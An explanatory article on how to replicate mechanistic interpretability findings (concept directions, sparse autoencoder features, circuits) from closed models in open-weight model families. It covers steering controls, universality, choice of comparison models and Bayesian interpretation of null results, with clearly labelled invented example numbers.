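# Replicating mechanistic interpretability findings across model families on a single GPU

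## What a mechanistic finding is and what it means to replicate one

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers record the numbers inside the network while it runs, look for structure in them, and change them to see what happens to the output. Ordinary evaluation only compares a model's answers with the right ones. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues for looking inside because two models can behave identically on a test while one relies on sound computation and the other on a brittle shortcut.

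A mechanistic finding describes one network and may not hold in others. Many of the best-known findings come from models whose internals only their developers can access, so an outsider who wants to check one has to look for it in a different model. How much that check can establish depends on the kind of finding and on how much two separately trained networks have in common.

### Inside a transformer

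Nearly all the models at issue are transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer then computes an update to that vector and adds it on. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers affect one another only through it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the sum out. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the residual stream after layer $\ell$ is

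$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and the two terms in the bracket are the contributions of the two halves of layer $k$.

The attention half consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head takes information from the residual stream at one token position and adds it to the stream at another, which lets a word late in a sentence depend on an earlier one. The other half, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has numbers. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts those scores into probabilities for the next token.

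Many mechanistic findings concern directions in the space of activations (the vectors a model computes along the way) rather than single units such as neurons. Early work did study single neurons, but as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, researchers found that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and that the same is true of attention heads. The individual numbers in the residual stream have no special standing either, because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

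### Directions, features and circuits

A concept direction is the simplest kind of finding. Researchers collect prompts that express a concept and prompts that do not, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) gives the formula for this difference of means:

$$\mathbf{u} = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+} \mathbf{a}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p \in D_-} \mathbf{a}(p)$$

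Here $D_+$ and $D_-$ are the two sets of prompts and $\mathbf{a}(p)$ is the activation for prompt $p$, often at its last token. For concreteness, take an imaginary model whose residual stream has only three numbers, and four statements about cities:

| Statement | Truth | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (3, 1, 2) |
| Rome is in Italy | true | (5, 3, 2) |
| Paris is in Italy | false | (0, 5, 1) |
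| Rome is in France | false | (2, 7, 3) |

The true statements average (4, 2, 2) and the false ones (1, 6, 2), so the truth direction is the difference, (3, −4, 0). It doesn't lie along a single axis, so a neuron-by-neuron search would have missed it. Dividing by its length, 5, gives the unit vector (0.6, −0.8, 0). To classify a new activation, say (3, 3, 5), we multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in the unit vector and add the results, which gives −0.6. The third number doesn't affect this score because it is multiplied by zero. The average true statement scores 0.8 and the average false one −4.2, so the new statement falls on the true side of the midpoint, −1.7.

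The same cities and countries appear on both sides of the table, so their contribution tends to cancel. If all the true statements had been about Europe and all the false ones about Asia, the direction would have mixed truth with geography. The prompts are therefore part of the finding, as are several smaller choices. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), one common method uses a single pair of prompts and another averages over many. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a further step in which researchers compute a candidate direction at each layer and token position, then choose one, often the one with the strongest or most interpretable effect. Anyone who repeats the study on another model has to make that choice again.

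A difference of means requires the researcher to name the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. An encoder turns the activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$, in which nearly every number is zero, and a decoder rebuilds $h$ from it. Training minimises

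$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt activation. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most of $z$ towards zero. With a residual stream of 4,096 numbers and a dictionary eight times as large, the SAE has 32,768 entries, each with its own direction. Barez and colleagues use "feature" broadly, for any geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. In work with SAEs the word usually means one dictionary entry. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, adopt that narrower sense, and they describe how features get their names: a language model looks at the passages on which a feature is active and writes a description. The label is then a guess about what the feature responds to, and it comes before any test of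 what the feature does.

SAE features also depend on the text that produced the activations. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which a refusal feature found with chat-formatted text failed to generalise when the same model processed web text. An SAE feature therefore depends on the model, the dictionary and the text, and a replication on a new model commonly changes more than one of these.

A larger claim is that a model contains a circuit, which Barez and colleagues define as a subgraph of the model's computation that contributes to some behaviour. Its nodes are heads, MLPs or features, and its edges are the flow of information between them. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. Suppose "Barack Obama" appeared earlier in a document and the current token is "Barack". One attention head has already stored, at the position of "Obama", the information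 that the previous token was "Barack". A second head, in a later layer, uses that information to attend to "Obama" and raise its score as the next token.

### From reading to causation

Some methods only observe the model. The logit lens (2020) applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at a middle layer, as if the model stopped there, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. This works to the extent that middle layers already write in the directions that the unembedding uses. As *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) explains, each token's row in that matrix is the direction in the residual stream that promotes the token. If "Paris" tops the list at layer 20 of 32, this suggests that the answer is present by then, but it does not establish that later layers use it.

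The same gap exists for concept directions. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark compared truth directions found in language models by difference of means and by logistic regression. The two directions were about equally accurate at separating true statements from false ones, but the difference-of-means direction had more causal influence on the model's outputs. Accurate classification is therefore weak evidence that a model uses a direction, and researchers need to intervene on the direction to test whether it does.

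Steering is one way to do so. The researcher adds a multiple of a direction $\mathbf{d}$ to the activation $\mathbf{x}$ while the model runs:

$$\mathbf{x} \rightarrow \mathbf{x} + \alpha\mathbf{d}$$

In the toy example, adding (3, −4, 0) to the average false activation (1, 6, 2) gives the average true one. If adding the direction in a real model raises the probability of the answer "TRUE", the direction has a causal effect. With an SAE, the researcher instead clamps one feature, which means fixing it at a chosen value. When Anthropic clamped a "transit infrastructure" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its maximum, the model's advice for reaching a nearby grocery store changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge". Lee and colleagues warn that the effect of steering can vary widely from input to input, and a few examples can easily hide this variation.

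Activation patching is the usual test for circuits. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect, for instance "The capital of France is" (clean) and "The capital of Italy is" (corrupted). The researcher runs the corrupted prompt but replaces the output of one component $k$, say a single attention head, with the value it had on the clean prompt. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, give the score as

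$$\Delta_F(k) = F\big(M^{(k)}_{\mathrm{patched}}(x_{\mathrm{corr}})\big) - F\big(M(x_{\mathrm{corr}})\big)$$

where $F$ might be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose $F$ is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one, and that patching one head lifts it to 2. The score is 6 out of a possible 8, and the head evidently carries much of the information about the country. Repeating this over all components locates a candidate circuit. Lan and colleagues add that a high score for every component does not show that each is necessary, that the choice between logits and probabilities can reverse the ranking of components, and that an ill-chosen corrupted prompt can push activations into a range the model never normally produces. Two teams can therefore patch the same model and draw different circuits.

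### Reproduction, replication and transfer

Scientists have used "reproduce" and "replicate" in contradictory ways. The Association for Computing Machinery, which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020 (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). A "replicated" badge from before May 2020 means what a "reproduced" badge means now. The new definitions broadly agree with the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), which defines reproducibility as consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and replicability as consistent results across studies that each gather their own data.

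In interpretability, a reproduction reruns a study on the same model with the same data and code. A replication repeats the procedure with newly made materials or on another model. Many researchers who replicate a finding hope to show transfer, which means that a finding made in one model also holds in another, in some respect the researcher stated beforehand. The National Academies' closest term is generalizability, the extent to which results apply in other contexts or populations. For the truth direction, rerunning the original scripts on the original model would be a reproduction, while repeating the procedure with new statements or on Google's Gemma would be a replication. To claim transfer, a researcher would have to specify what should recur in Gemma, for example that adding the direction to false statements closes at least half the gap between the two answers.

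*MURANO* (2026), which presents a software library for such experiments, comes close to a pure reproduction. It repeats the truth-direction intervention on the open model LLaMA-2, using the same kind of city statements as the original but its own code. Adding the direction to false statements covers 0.88 of the gap between the "TRUE" and "FALSE" probabilities, compared with 0.85 in the original, and subtracting it from true statements covers 0.98, compared with 0.97. These results agree closely, but in a separate comparison of classifier accuracy over 24 pairs of values, the largest discrepancy with the original was 10.53 percentage points. If rewriting the pipeline can change an accuracy figure that much, a ten-point difference between Llama and Gemma is not, by itself, strong evidence that the models differ.

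Replication is a matter of degree, as the National Academies stress, and two studies can disagree without either being entirely wrong. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that each was partly right. The two papers had used methods that made their results incomparable, and readers could not have learned this from either paper alone.

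### From Claude to Llama

Outsiders cannot reproduce, in the strict sense, much of the work that shaped the field. Anthropic found its SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet and, later, its emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and outsiders cannot access the internals of either model. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) conclude that closed models do not suffice for mechanistic interpretability, and they know of none that supplies its internal states. Companies also change and retire their models, so even a purely behavioural result may become impossible to check. Open-weight models remove these obstacles, though Michaelov and colleagues note that some questions also need the training data or code. In practice, outsiders have a set of open models of roughly 1 to 30 billion parameters, the size range in which one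 well-equipped GPU is still useful.

Whether work on those models bears on Claude depends on universality, the hypothesis that separately trained networks develop similar internals. Ronge and colleagues distinguish a strong form, in which all models necessarily converge on the same fundamental primitives, from a weak one. In the weak form, features depend on task, data and architecture, and models under similar constraints arrive at similar features.

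Ronge and colleagues tested Anthropic's SAE claims on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and they say that they assume the weak form. They need that assumption to draw conclusions about Claude from results in Llama. If a feature reported in Claude is missing from Llama, or appears but steers badly, as several did in their tests, this counts against the original claim only if Llama should have had such a feature. The reason to expect one is that both models learned to predict similar text and then to act as assistants. Without that reason, a failure or a success tells us only about Llama. Some of Anthropic's claims are about the method, for instance that SAEs produce interpretable features in large models, and Llama can be used to test general claims like that directly.

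The literature defines weak universality inconsistently, so it matters which definition is meant. Ronge and colleagues cite Bereska and Gavves's review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), for the distinction, but the review words it more cautiously. According to the review, models converge on analogous solutions, while the specific features and circuits may vary with architecture, settings or even the random seed. Barez and colleagues instead use weak universality for shared algorithms and strong universality for shared representations. If only algorithms recur, the absence of a particular Claude feature from Llama is unsurprising and refutes very little.

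The evidence favours something like this looser version. Olsson and colleagues observe in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that attention heads that look at the previous token seem to form in many transformer language models. But Chughtai and colleagues, who trained small networks on operations from group theory for *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), saw all the mechanisms behind a single behaviour only after examining many more networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) offers a way to reconcile such results by proposing that networks can share a high-level algorithm while differing in their lower-level machinery. Barez and colleagues find less support for the claim that the representations themselves converge, partly because the similarity measures behind it have proved fragile.

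The phrase "the same circuit" is unclear. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 5 of layer 3 to do the same job in two models, even if they have identical architecture and training data. Researchers therefore have to decide which similarities would count as the same circuit, and that decision is worth little if they make it after seeing the results.

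## Deciding what would count as transfer, and in which models

Suppose a company reports that its proprietary model contains a direction for false premises, about two-thirds of the way through the layers. The direction separates questions such as "Why did Einstein invent the telephone?" from ordinary ones, and adding it to the activations makes the model correct the user more often. An outsider who tries to replicate this in an open model will probably find that only part of it holds. Whether that counts as a success depends on which part of the finding mattered, and this is easier to decide before seeing the results.

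### Five claims in one finding

The company has made at least five claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | What to measure in the new model |
|---|---|
| The behaviour occurs | How often the model corrects a false premise unaided |
| The representation exists | Whether a direction sorts new questions into false-premise and ordinary ones |
| It sits at a comparable depth | The layer where this sorting works best, as a fraction of all layers |
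| It has the same causal role | Whether adding the direction produces more corrections than adding a random one |
| The model uses the same algorithm | Whether the steps from question to correction match |

A model can pass one of these tests and fail the next. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort interpretability claims by the evidence they need. Observation supports claims of association, and intervention supports claims about what changes when the model is edited. Counterfactual claims are about what would have happened on one particular prompt. Weaker evidence doesn't support a stronger kind of claim. In their running example, the activations at some layer may predict refusal only because an earlier layer encodes something else that drives both. If editing the activations raises the refusal rate, that shows the edit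 has an effect on the prompts tested, but not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism.

Experiments that move activations from one model into another show that similar representations need not play the same causal role. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) covers three pairs of chatbot-style models. Internal states aligned in all three pairs, and a fitted mapping identified the matching state well above chance, but inserting the mapped states during text generation had an effect in only one pair. Mistral-7B had some of the best mapping scores but showed no measurable effect. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) also reports that high similarity between models did not make their activations interchangeable.

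These tests are harder than most replications need. A translated activation can fail simply because it is too far from anything the receiving model normally produces. A replicator would avoid this problem by finding the direction afresh in the new model and steering with that. Even so, similar geometry is poor evidence of a similar causal role.

Steering needs controls, because pushing activations hard in any direction changes the output. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) sets a usable standard. Each steering run has three controls of equal length: a random direction, a direction at right angles to the real one, and a direction from the wrong layer or the wrong model. The effect counts as specific only if every control produces an effect less than half as large.

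Claims about depth are often imprecise. Anthropic described the layer its emotion vectors came from in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as about two-thirds of the way through the model, but did not disclose how many layers the model has. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, which compares six of Google's Gemma 2 models, had to turn that description into a rule for choosing layers. Two-thirds of the smallest model's 26 layers is 17.33, so Hollowell fixed layer 17 in advance and named layer 18 as a check. A replicator can hardly be more precise when the original model is closed, so a claim of "comparable depth" should specify a band of layers rather than a single layer.

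### Trott's axes of correspondence

Trott's theory of generalizability starts from a sampling problem. Interpretability researchers want conclusions about language models in general, but they study particular ones, each with its own architecture, starting parameters and training data, and nobody knows what a representative sample would look like. Neurophysiologists have a similar problem, since no two brains have the same wiring, and they manage by comparing cells in several respects. Trott proposes five such respects, or axes of correspondence, for components of neural networks:

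- **Functional**: components that do the same job exist in each model, wherever they are.
- **Positional**: they sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- **Developmental**: they emerge at a similar point in training, say after 2 billion tokens.
- **Relational**: they connect to other components in the same way, for instance by sitting one layer after heads of another type.
- **Configurational**: they occupy the same kind of region or shape in the space of weights or activations.

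Only the functional axis is needed to say that two components do the same thing. The others make the comparison more informative and can raise confidence in it. Induction heads are similar across models on four of the five axes: heads with that function appear in models of many sizes, follow similar training trajectories, depend on previous-token heads by definition, and tend to occupy similar relative depths.

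Trott also considers mechanisms good candidates for generalizing if they operate directly on sequences of tokens and obviously help predict the next one. Mechanisms that researchers define through a human concept are less promising, so by this standard we shouldn't be too confident that a false-premise direction will generalize.

To test the framework, Trott chose about the easiest case available: attention heads that look at the immediately preceding token. The models were four sizes of Pythia, a family built for research, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size comes in nine versions that differ only in random seed, and Trott examined 16 checkpoints from the training of each, using sentences from ten English stories and an ordinary laptop. Trott scores a head $h$ on a sentence of $n$ tokens with a plain average,

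$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{a_2 + a_3 + \dots + a_n}{n-1}$$

where $a_i$ is the share of its attention that the head gives to the previous token when it processes token $i$. A head that gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of its attention to the previous token in a four-token sentence scores 0.8.

Strong previous-token heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in all four model sizes, and one curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in the top head's score. The training curves of two seeds of the same size correlated at 0.99 on average, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. In larger models, the score started rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher.

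The heads' positions were much less regular. In the 14-million-parameter model, the heads tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. Positions also differed between model sizes, though the heads tended somewhat towards the middle layers. Scoring the heads differently changed the results for position but not for timing. If a new seed can move a head by a layer, a one-layer difference in another model family should hardly count as a failure to transfer.

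The timing result is real, but a correlation of 0.95 is somewhat easier to obtain than it may seem, because any two curves that stay flat and then climb at about the same step will correlate strongly. Larger models also have more heads, so their best head is likely to score higher for that reason alone. Trott measured where heads attend but not what they contribute to the model's predictions, so the functional axis remains untested.

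Interventions can give less consistent results. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) trained models under 25 conditions with three seeds each and used an intervention to measure which mechanism the models relied on. In the five conditions with the least redundancy in the training documents, the measure averaged 0.27 with one seed and 0.54 and 0.63 with the other two. Over the fifteen runs, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.98. Repeating a run with the same seed gave bit-identical training, so the seed alone caused the differences. The paper declined to assign a mechanism to any single condition. Someone who compares one Llama with one Gemma can't check for seed effects this way, and the difference they find may be no larger than the difference between two Llamas trained from different seeds.

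Two of the objections Trott answers matter for replicators. The first is that nobody may need a theory of generalization if automated tools can find circuits in any model. Trott replies that researchers would still need a vocabulary for describing how those circuits are alike. One could add that the tools don't help with closed models, where outsiders have to generalize because they can't inspect the internals. The second objection is that most developers release neither seeds nor training checkpoints. Trott concedes this and points to Pythia and OLMo 2 as exceptions. Claude is not an exception, so the developmental axis is unavailable for findings in it.

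### When two mechanisms count as equivalent

The claim that two models use the same algorithm needs a definition of "same", and the usual one comes from causal abstraction, a framework for deciding whether a network implements a given algorithm. For example, an algorithm might add three numbers by summing the first two and then adding the third. If it runs on 1 + 2 + 3 but its intermediate sum is replaced with the one from 4 + 5 + 6, it computes 9 + 3 and returns 12. To test a network, a researcher finds neurons that might hold the intermediate sum and copies their values from the second problem into the first, a technique called activation patching. A network that implements the algorithm should also answer 12.

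*Parasite Features* (2026) gives the strict version, called constructive abstraction. The network $N$ and the algorithm $A$ are equivalent if some set of neurons exists for which

$$\mathbf{y}_N^{s \to b} = \mathbf{y}_A^{s \to b}$$

for every pair of a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, where $\mathbf{y}^{s \to b}$ is the output after the swap. Two models share an algorithm if both pass this test for it. Looser versions let the network store the intermediate value in a hidden form that the researcher first has to decode. They are more realistic, since models rarely keep a quantity in its own set of neurons, but somebody has to limit how elaborate the decoding may be. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite a proof that with no limit, under mild assumptions, practically any network counts as implementing any algorithm.

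Researchers can also run the swap between two networks. According to *Portable Semantics, Private Dialects* (2026), Grant's Model Alignment Search (2025) does this for networks trained from different seeds. The method learns a reversible mapping between the two networks and uses it to carry the value of a variable, such as a count, from one into the other.

All of this assumes that somebody can write the algorithm down. Sun and Toneva try to do without one. Their procedure, Congruity, needs a circuit that researchers have already located in each model. It alters components outside the circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact, and so generates many variants of both models. It then checks whether a variant of model 1 has internal representations closer to another variant of model 1 or to a variant of model 2, where "closer" means that a linear map converts one set into the other with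 less error. If the models share an algorithm, the two answers should be about equally common. The score is

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

where $n$ is the number of rounds, each with one comparison starting from either model, and $s$ counts the comparisons in which a variant was closer to its own model. In ten rounds there are 20 comparisons. If all 20 favour the variant's own model, the score is 0; if 10 do, it is 1; if 13 do, it is 0.7.

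Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on networks whose algorithms they already knew. They hand-wrote six algorithms that check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 networks for each. All 600 networks solved the task with at least 96% accuracy, so the algorithms could not be distinguished by behaviour. Congruity separated sorting from counting, with scores averaging 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the two types.

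Sun and Toneva then tested real models on indirect object identification, a standard test of circuits in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. Earlier studies had also found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia, but Sun and Toneva took their circuits from those studies, so the agreement is not fully independent. They conclude that for this task, researchers could interpret the 160-million-parameter Pythia and apply the result to the 2.8-billion-parameter one. That is encouraging for anyone with a single GPU, but it concerns one task within one family, and the low scores between families suggest that an interpretation of one family would not transfer to the other.

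A more practical notion of correspondence requires only that knowing the important components of one model helps to predict those of another. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, learned a mapping from the 528 attention heads and MLPs of a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 to the 700 of a 3-billion one. They scored circuits by how much of the full model's performance survives when only the circuit runs normally, averaged over circuit sizes. On tasks not used to learn the mapping, predicted circuits scored 0.44 on average, against 0.25 for a random mapping and 0.38 for circuits found directly in the larger model. Scores fell for larger gaps in size and were much lower in Qwen 2.5. On one set of science questions, scrambling the small model's component scores before mapping them still gave 0.40, compared with 0.47 unscrambled,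 so some of the success evidently comes from components that matter for almost every task.

"Equivalent" is also used to describe how closely an SAE reconstructs a layer of a single model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an SAE δ-equivalent to a model's layer if its reconstruction is never off by more than δ in any coordinate, over a given set of inputs. Two models could each have an SAE that meets this definition with a very small δ and still work quite differently.

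### Choosing models that separate the explanations

Trying to replicate a Claude finding in a small base model takes the least compute, but it changes nearly everything at once: the developer, architecture, training data, tokenizer, size, and whether the model has had any post-training. If the finding still appears, none of these changes was enough to destroy it. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), also by Hollowell, found most of the structure reported in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the base version of Gemma 2 27B. If the structure had not reappeared, the experiment could not have shown which change was responsible.

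A nested design separates them by changing as little as possible at each step.

| Comparison | What changes | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds of one model | The random start of training | Few developers release several seeds |
| Base and tuned version | Post-training | The chat format changes the prompts too |
| Sizes within a family | Number of parameters and layers | The developer may train small models differently |
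| A second family | Developer, data, architecture, tokenizer | Everything changes together |

Testing whether the effect of post-training depends on size requires at least four models from one family, a base and a tuned version at each of two sizes. Repeating the test in a second family shows whether the pattern is specific to the first developer's models. Models that differ only in random seed give a rough idea of how much two models differ when nothing of interest has changed, but they usually have to come from a research family such as Pythia. To keep prompts equal, Hollowell gave base and tuned models identical raw text with no chat format, so the tuned models ran outside the setting their developers trained them for.

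The six Gemma 2 models share a tokenizer, data and lineage, so their results are not independent evidence. As Hollowell acknowledges, even if all six agreed perfectly, we couldn't tell whether a finding was specific to Gemma 2 or true of transformers in general. We may therefore learn less about Claude from six models in one family than from two models in different families.

Differences in training method can confound comparisons between model sizes. Developers often train small models by distillation, in which the small model learns to match a larger model's output probabilities instead of learning only from the text. Google distilled the 2-billion and 9-billion versions of Gemma 2 and trained the 27-billion one from scratch. Hollowell found little change from the smallest model to the middle one and some abrupt differences at the largest, but the training method also changes at the largest,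 so we cannot attribute those differences to size. Hollowell suggests choosing a second family whose training method stays the same at every size. Another suggestion is to run at least one pair of models in each family on test material from a different source, so that researchers can tell whether a failure comes from the models or the material.

Tokenizers matter because many methods read or write single tokens. The Jacobian lens, for example, describes an activation using single tokens that the model may later output, so it can only find concepts that have their own token. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* describes a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens. On ambiguous sentences, the lens returned tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence". The reviewer suspects that English-language models have the same internal states but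 no single token that would reveal them. In a naive comparison, the concept would appear to be present in Qwen and absent from Llama, when the difference is in the vocabulary. Arithmetic has a similar problem, because a model that stores 60 as one token has a different task from a model that splits it into 6 and 0. Comparing models only on words or numbers that are single tokens in both avoids these problems.

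The choice of second family depends on the claim. *CircuitKIT* (2026) ran one circuit-discovery method with the same settings on six families and lists how they differ. Pythia and Phi-2 compute attention and the MLP in parallel. GPT-2 learns a vector for each position, while Llama, Gemma and Qwen encode position by rotating their attention vectors. A claim about how an attention head feeds the MLP in its own layer should be tested in a parallel model, where no such path exists. A claim about previous-token heads should be tested in a model that handles position differently from the original. Each run took between 86 and 366 seconds on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, so compute is rarely a good reason to test a small circuit in only one family.

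### The capability floor

Replicators should first measure how well each model performs the task and set a minimum below which they will draw no conclusion about the mechanism, because a model that cannot do a task cannot be used to study how it does it. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) follow common practice and study each model only on tasks that it performs with reasonable accuracy, which left GPT-2 small with two of their four tasks. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* similarly advises replicators to write new multi-step questions that their own model can answer without writing out its reasoning.

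Keeping only the prompts that a weak model solves assumes that all prompts for a task rely on the same mechanism, and Rai and colleagues give good reason to doubt that. They wrote variants of the same task, found a circuit for each, and tested each circuit on the other variants, scoring it by faithfulness (how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's performance). Of 136 pairs of variants, only 43 transferred in both directions, while 86 transferred in one direction and 7 in neither.

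One of their tasks lists objects and boxes ("The key is in box D, the rose is in box C") and then asks what a given box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. If a weaker model can answer only questions about early objects, filtering out the ones it gets wrong would leave a set on which even Qwen mostly uses the first-object circuit. The comparison would then be about a mechanism the original study may never have examined.

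A good overall score won't reveal the problem. When Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic and box questions in equal parts, they found a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B with a faithfulness of 0.92 on the arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes. But the circuit for arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, which is worse than having no circuit. Researchers can guard against this by sorting prompts by difficulty and comparing models on the prompts that both solve. If the original model is closed, the second safeguard fails because outside researchers can't rerun the model on the easy half.

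### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher tests the false-premise direction on 200 false-premise questions. The models are the base and tuned versions of Alpha at 3 and 12 billion parameters, plus a tuned model from another developer, Beta 8B. The researcher writes down the thresholds before running anything, which is the simplest form of preregistration. The direction must classify at least 80% of new questions correctly, and the best layer must lie between 0.55 and 0.75 of the model's depth. Steering must add at least 10 percentage points to the correction rate, and a random direction must add less than half as much. A steering failure counts only if the model corrects the false premise in at least 30% of the questions without steering.

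| Invented model | Corrects unaided | Classifies correctly | Best depth | Steering adds | Random direction adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha 3B base | 4% | 81% | 0.58 | 1 | 0 |
| Alpha 3B tuned | 22% | 84% | 0.60 | 5 | 3 |
| Alpha 12B base | 9% | 90% | 0.65 | 6 | 1 |
| Alpha 12B tuned | 61% | 93% | 0.64 | 24 | 3 |
| Beta 8B tuned | 55% | 91% | 0.41 | 19 | 4 |

The representation transfers to all five models. The causal role transfers to the two models that clear the floor, and remains an open question in the other three. The claim about depth holds throughout Alpha but fails in Beta, so it seems specific to Alpha. Post-training adds 18 points to the behaviour at 3 billion parameters and 52 at 12 billion, but hardly changes how well the direction classifies. This suggests that the base model already represents false premises and later learns to act on them. The researcher did not test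 the algorithm, so whether it transfers is unknown. Someone who had run only Alpha 3B base, which needs the least compute of the five, would have seen an increase of one point and might have reported a failed replication.

Filtering can mislead here too, by making two models seem to use different mechanisms when the difference comes from the questions each one corrects. Alpha 3B tuned corrects 44 questions, nearly all about very famous people. Suppose that subtracting the direction undoes only 3 of these corrections, but 50 of the 122 in Alpha 12B tuned. If it undoes only 4 of the larger model's corrections on the same 44 questions, both models apparently handle the famous cases without the direction.

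### From open models back to the closed one

How much any of this says about the closed model depends on how likely the open model was to show the effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reader gives the company's finding a 70% chance of being real. If it is real, a comparable open model would show it with probability 0.9 and a much weaker one with probability 0.3. If it is not, either would appear to show it 5% of the time. After a null result on the weak model, the reader should believe the finding with probability

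$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.7}{0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.95} \approx 0.63$$

which is barely lower than before. The same null on the comparable model would bring it down to about 0.20. A positive result raises it to 0.93 on the weak model and 0.98 on the comparable one. The 0.9 and the 0.3 are where the assumption of universality enters, and a reader who doubts that models share their internals should lower both, which makes every null less informative.

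A positive result shows that the phenomenon is not unique to the closed model. It does not confirm the company's measurement, and it is weaker evidence if the method tends to find the effect even when it is absent. If the method would give a false positive 60% of the time, success on the comparable model raises the reader's confidence only from 70% to 78%. A positive result also supports only the claim that the researcher tested. Hollowell did no steering, so the Gemma studies support the claim that emotion geometry recurs but do not show whether it affects what Gemma writes.

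The original researchers should worry most about a null result on a capable model where the method has been shown to work. It refutes any claim that all language models have the mechanism and weakens any general claim about the method. The finding in the closed model may still be true, but its defenders must explain what makes that model different. If the representation is present but steering fails, the result casts doubt only on the causal claim.

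Null results on weak models are common because most people can run only weak models. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a self-described beginner reports that the Jacobian lens did worse than the older logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The author checked the code carefully and refitted the lens on 150 text sequences instead of 30, with almost no change. Anthropic used about 1,000, but its own tests suggest that ten are nearly enough, so sample size is probably not the reason. A likelier reason, which the author also raises, is that the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2 and so leaves little to correct. Both GPT-2 models have under 400 million parameters, whereas the Qwen replication used a model with 27 billion and found much of what Anthropic had described. The GPT-2 result is useful evidence about where the lens stops helping,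 but very weak evidence about how well it works on Claude.

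## What one GPU can and cannot run

Memory, rather than speed, usually limits most people to weak models. A slow experiment can run overnight, but a model that doesn't fit on the card either won't run or needs workarounds that make it far slower. Most small-scale work uses either gaming cards such as the RTX 4090, with 24 GB of memory, or H100s rented by the hour, with 80 GB.

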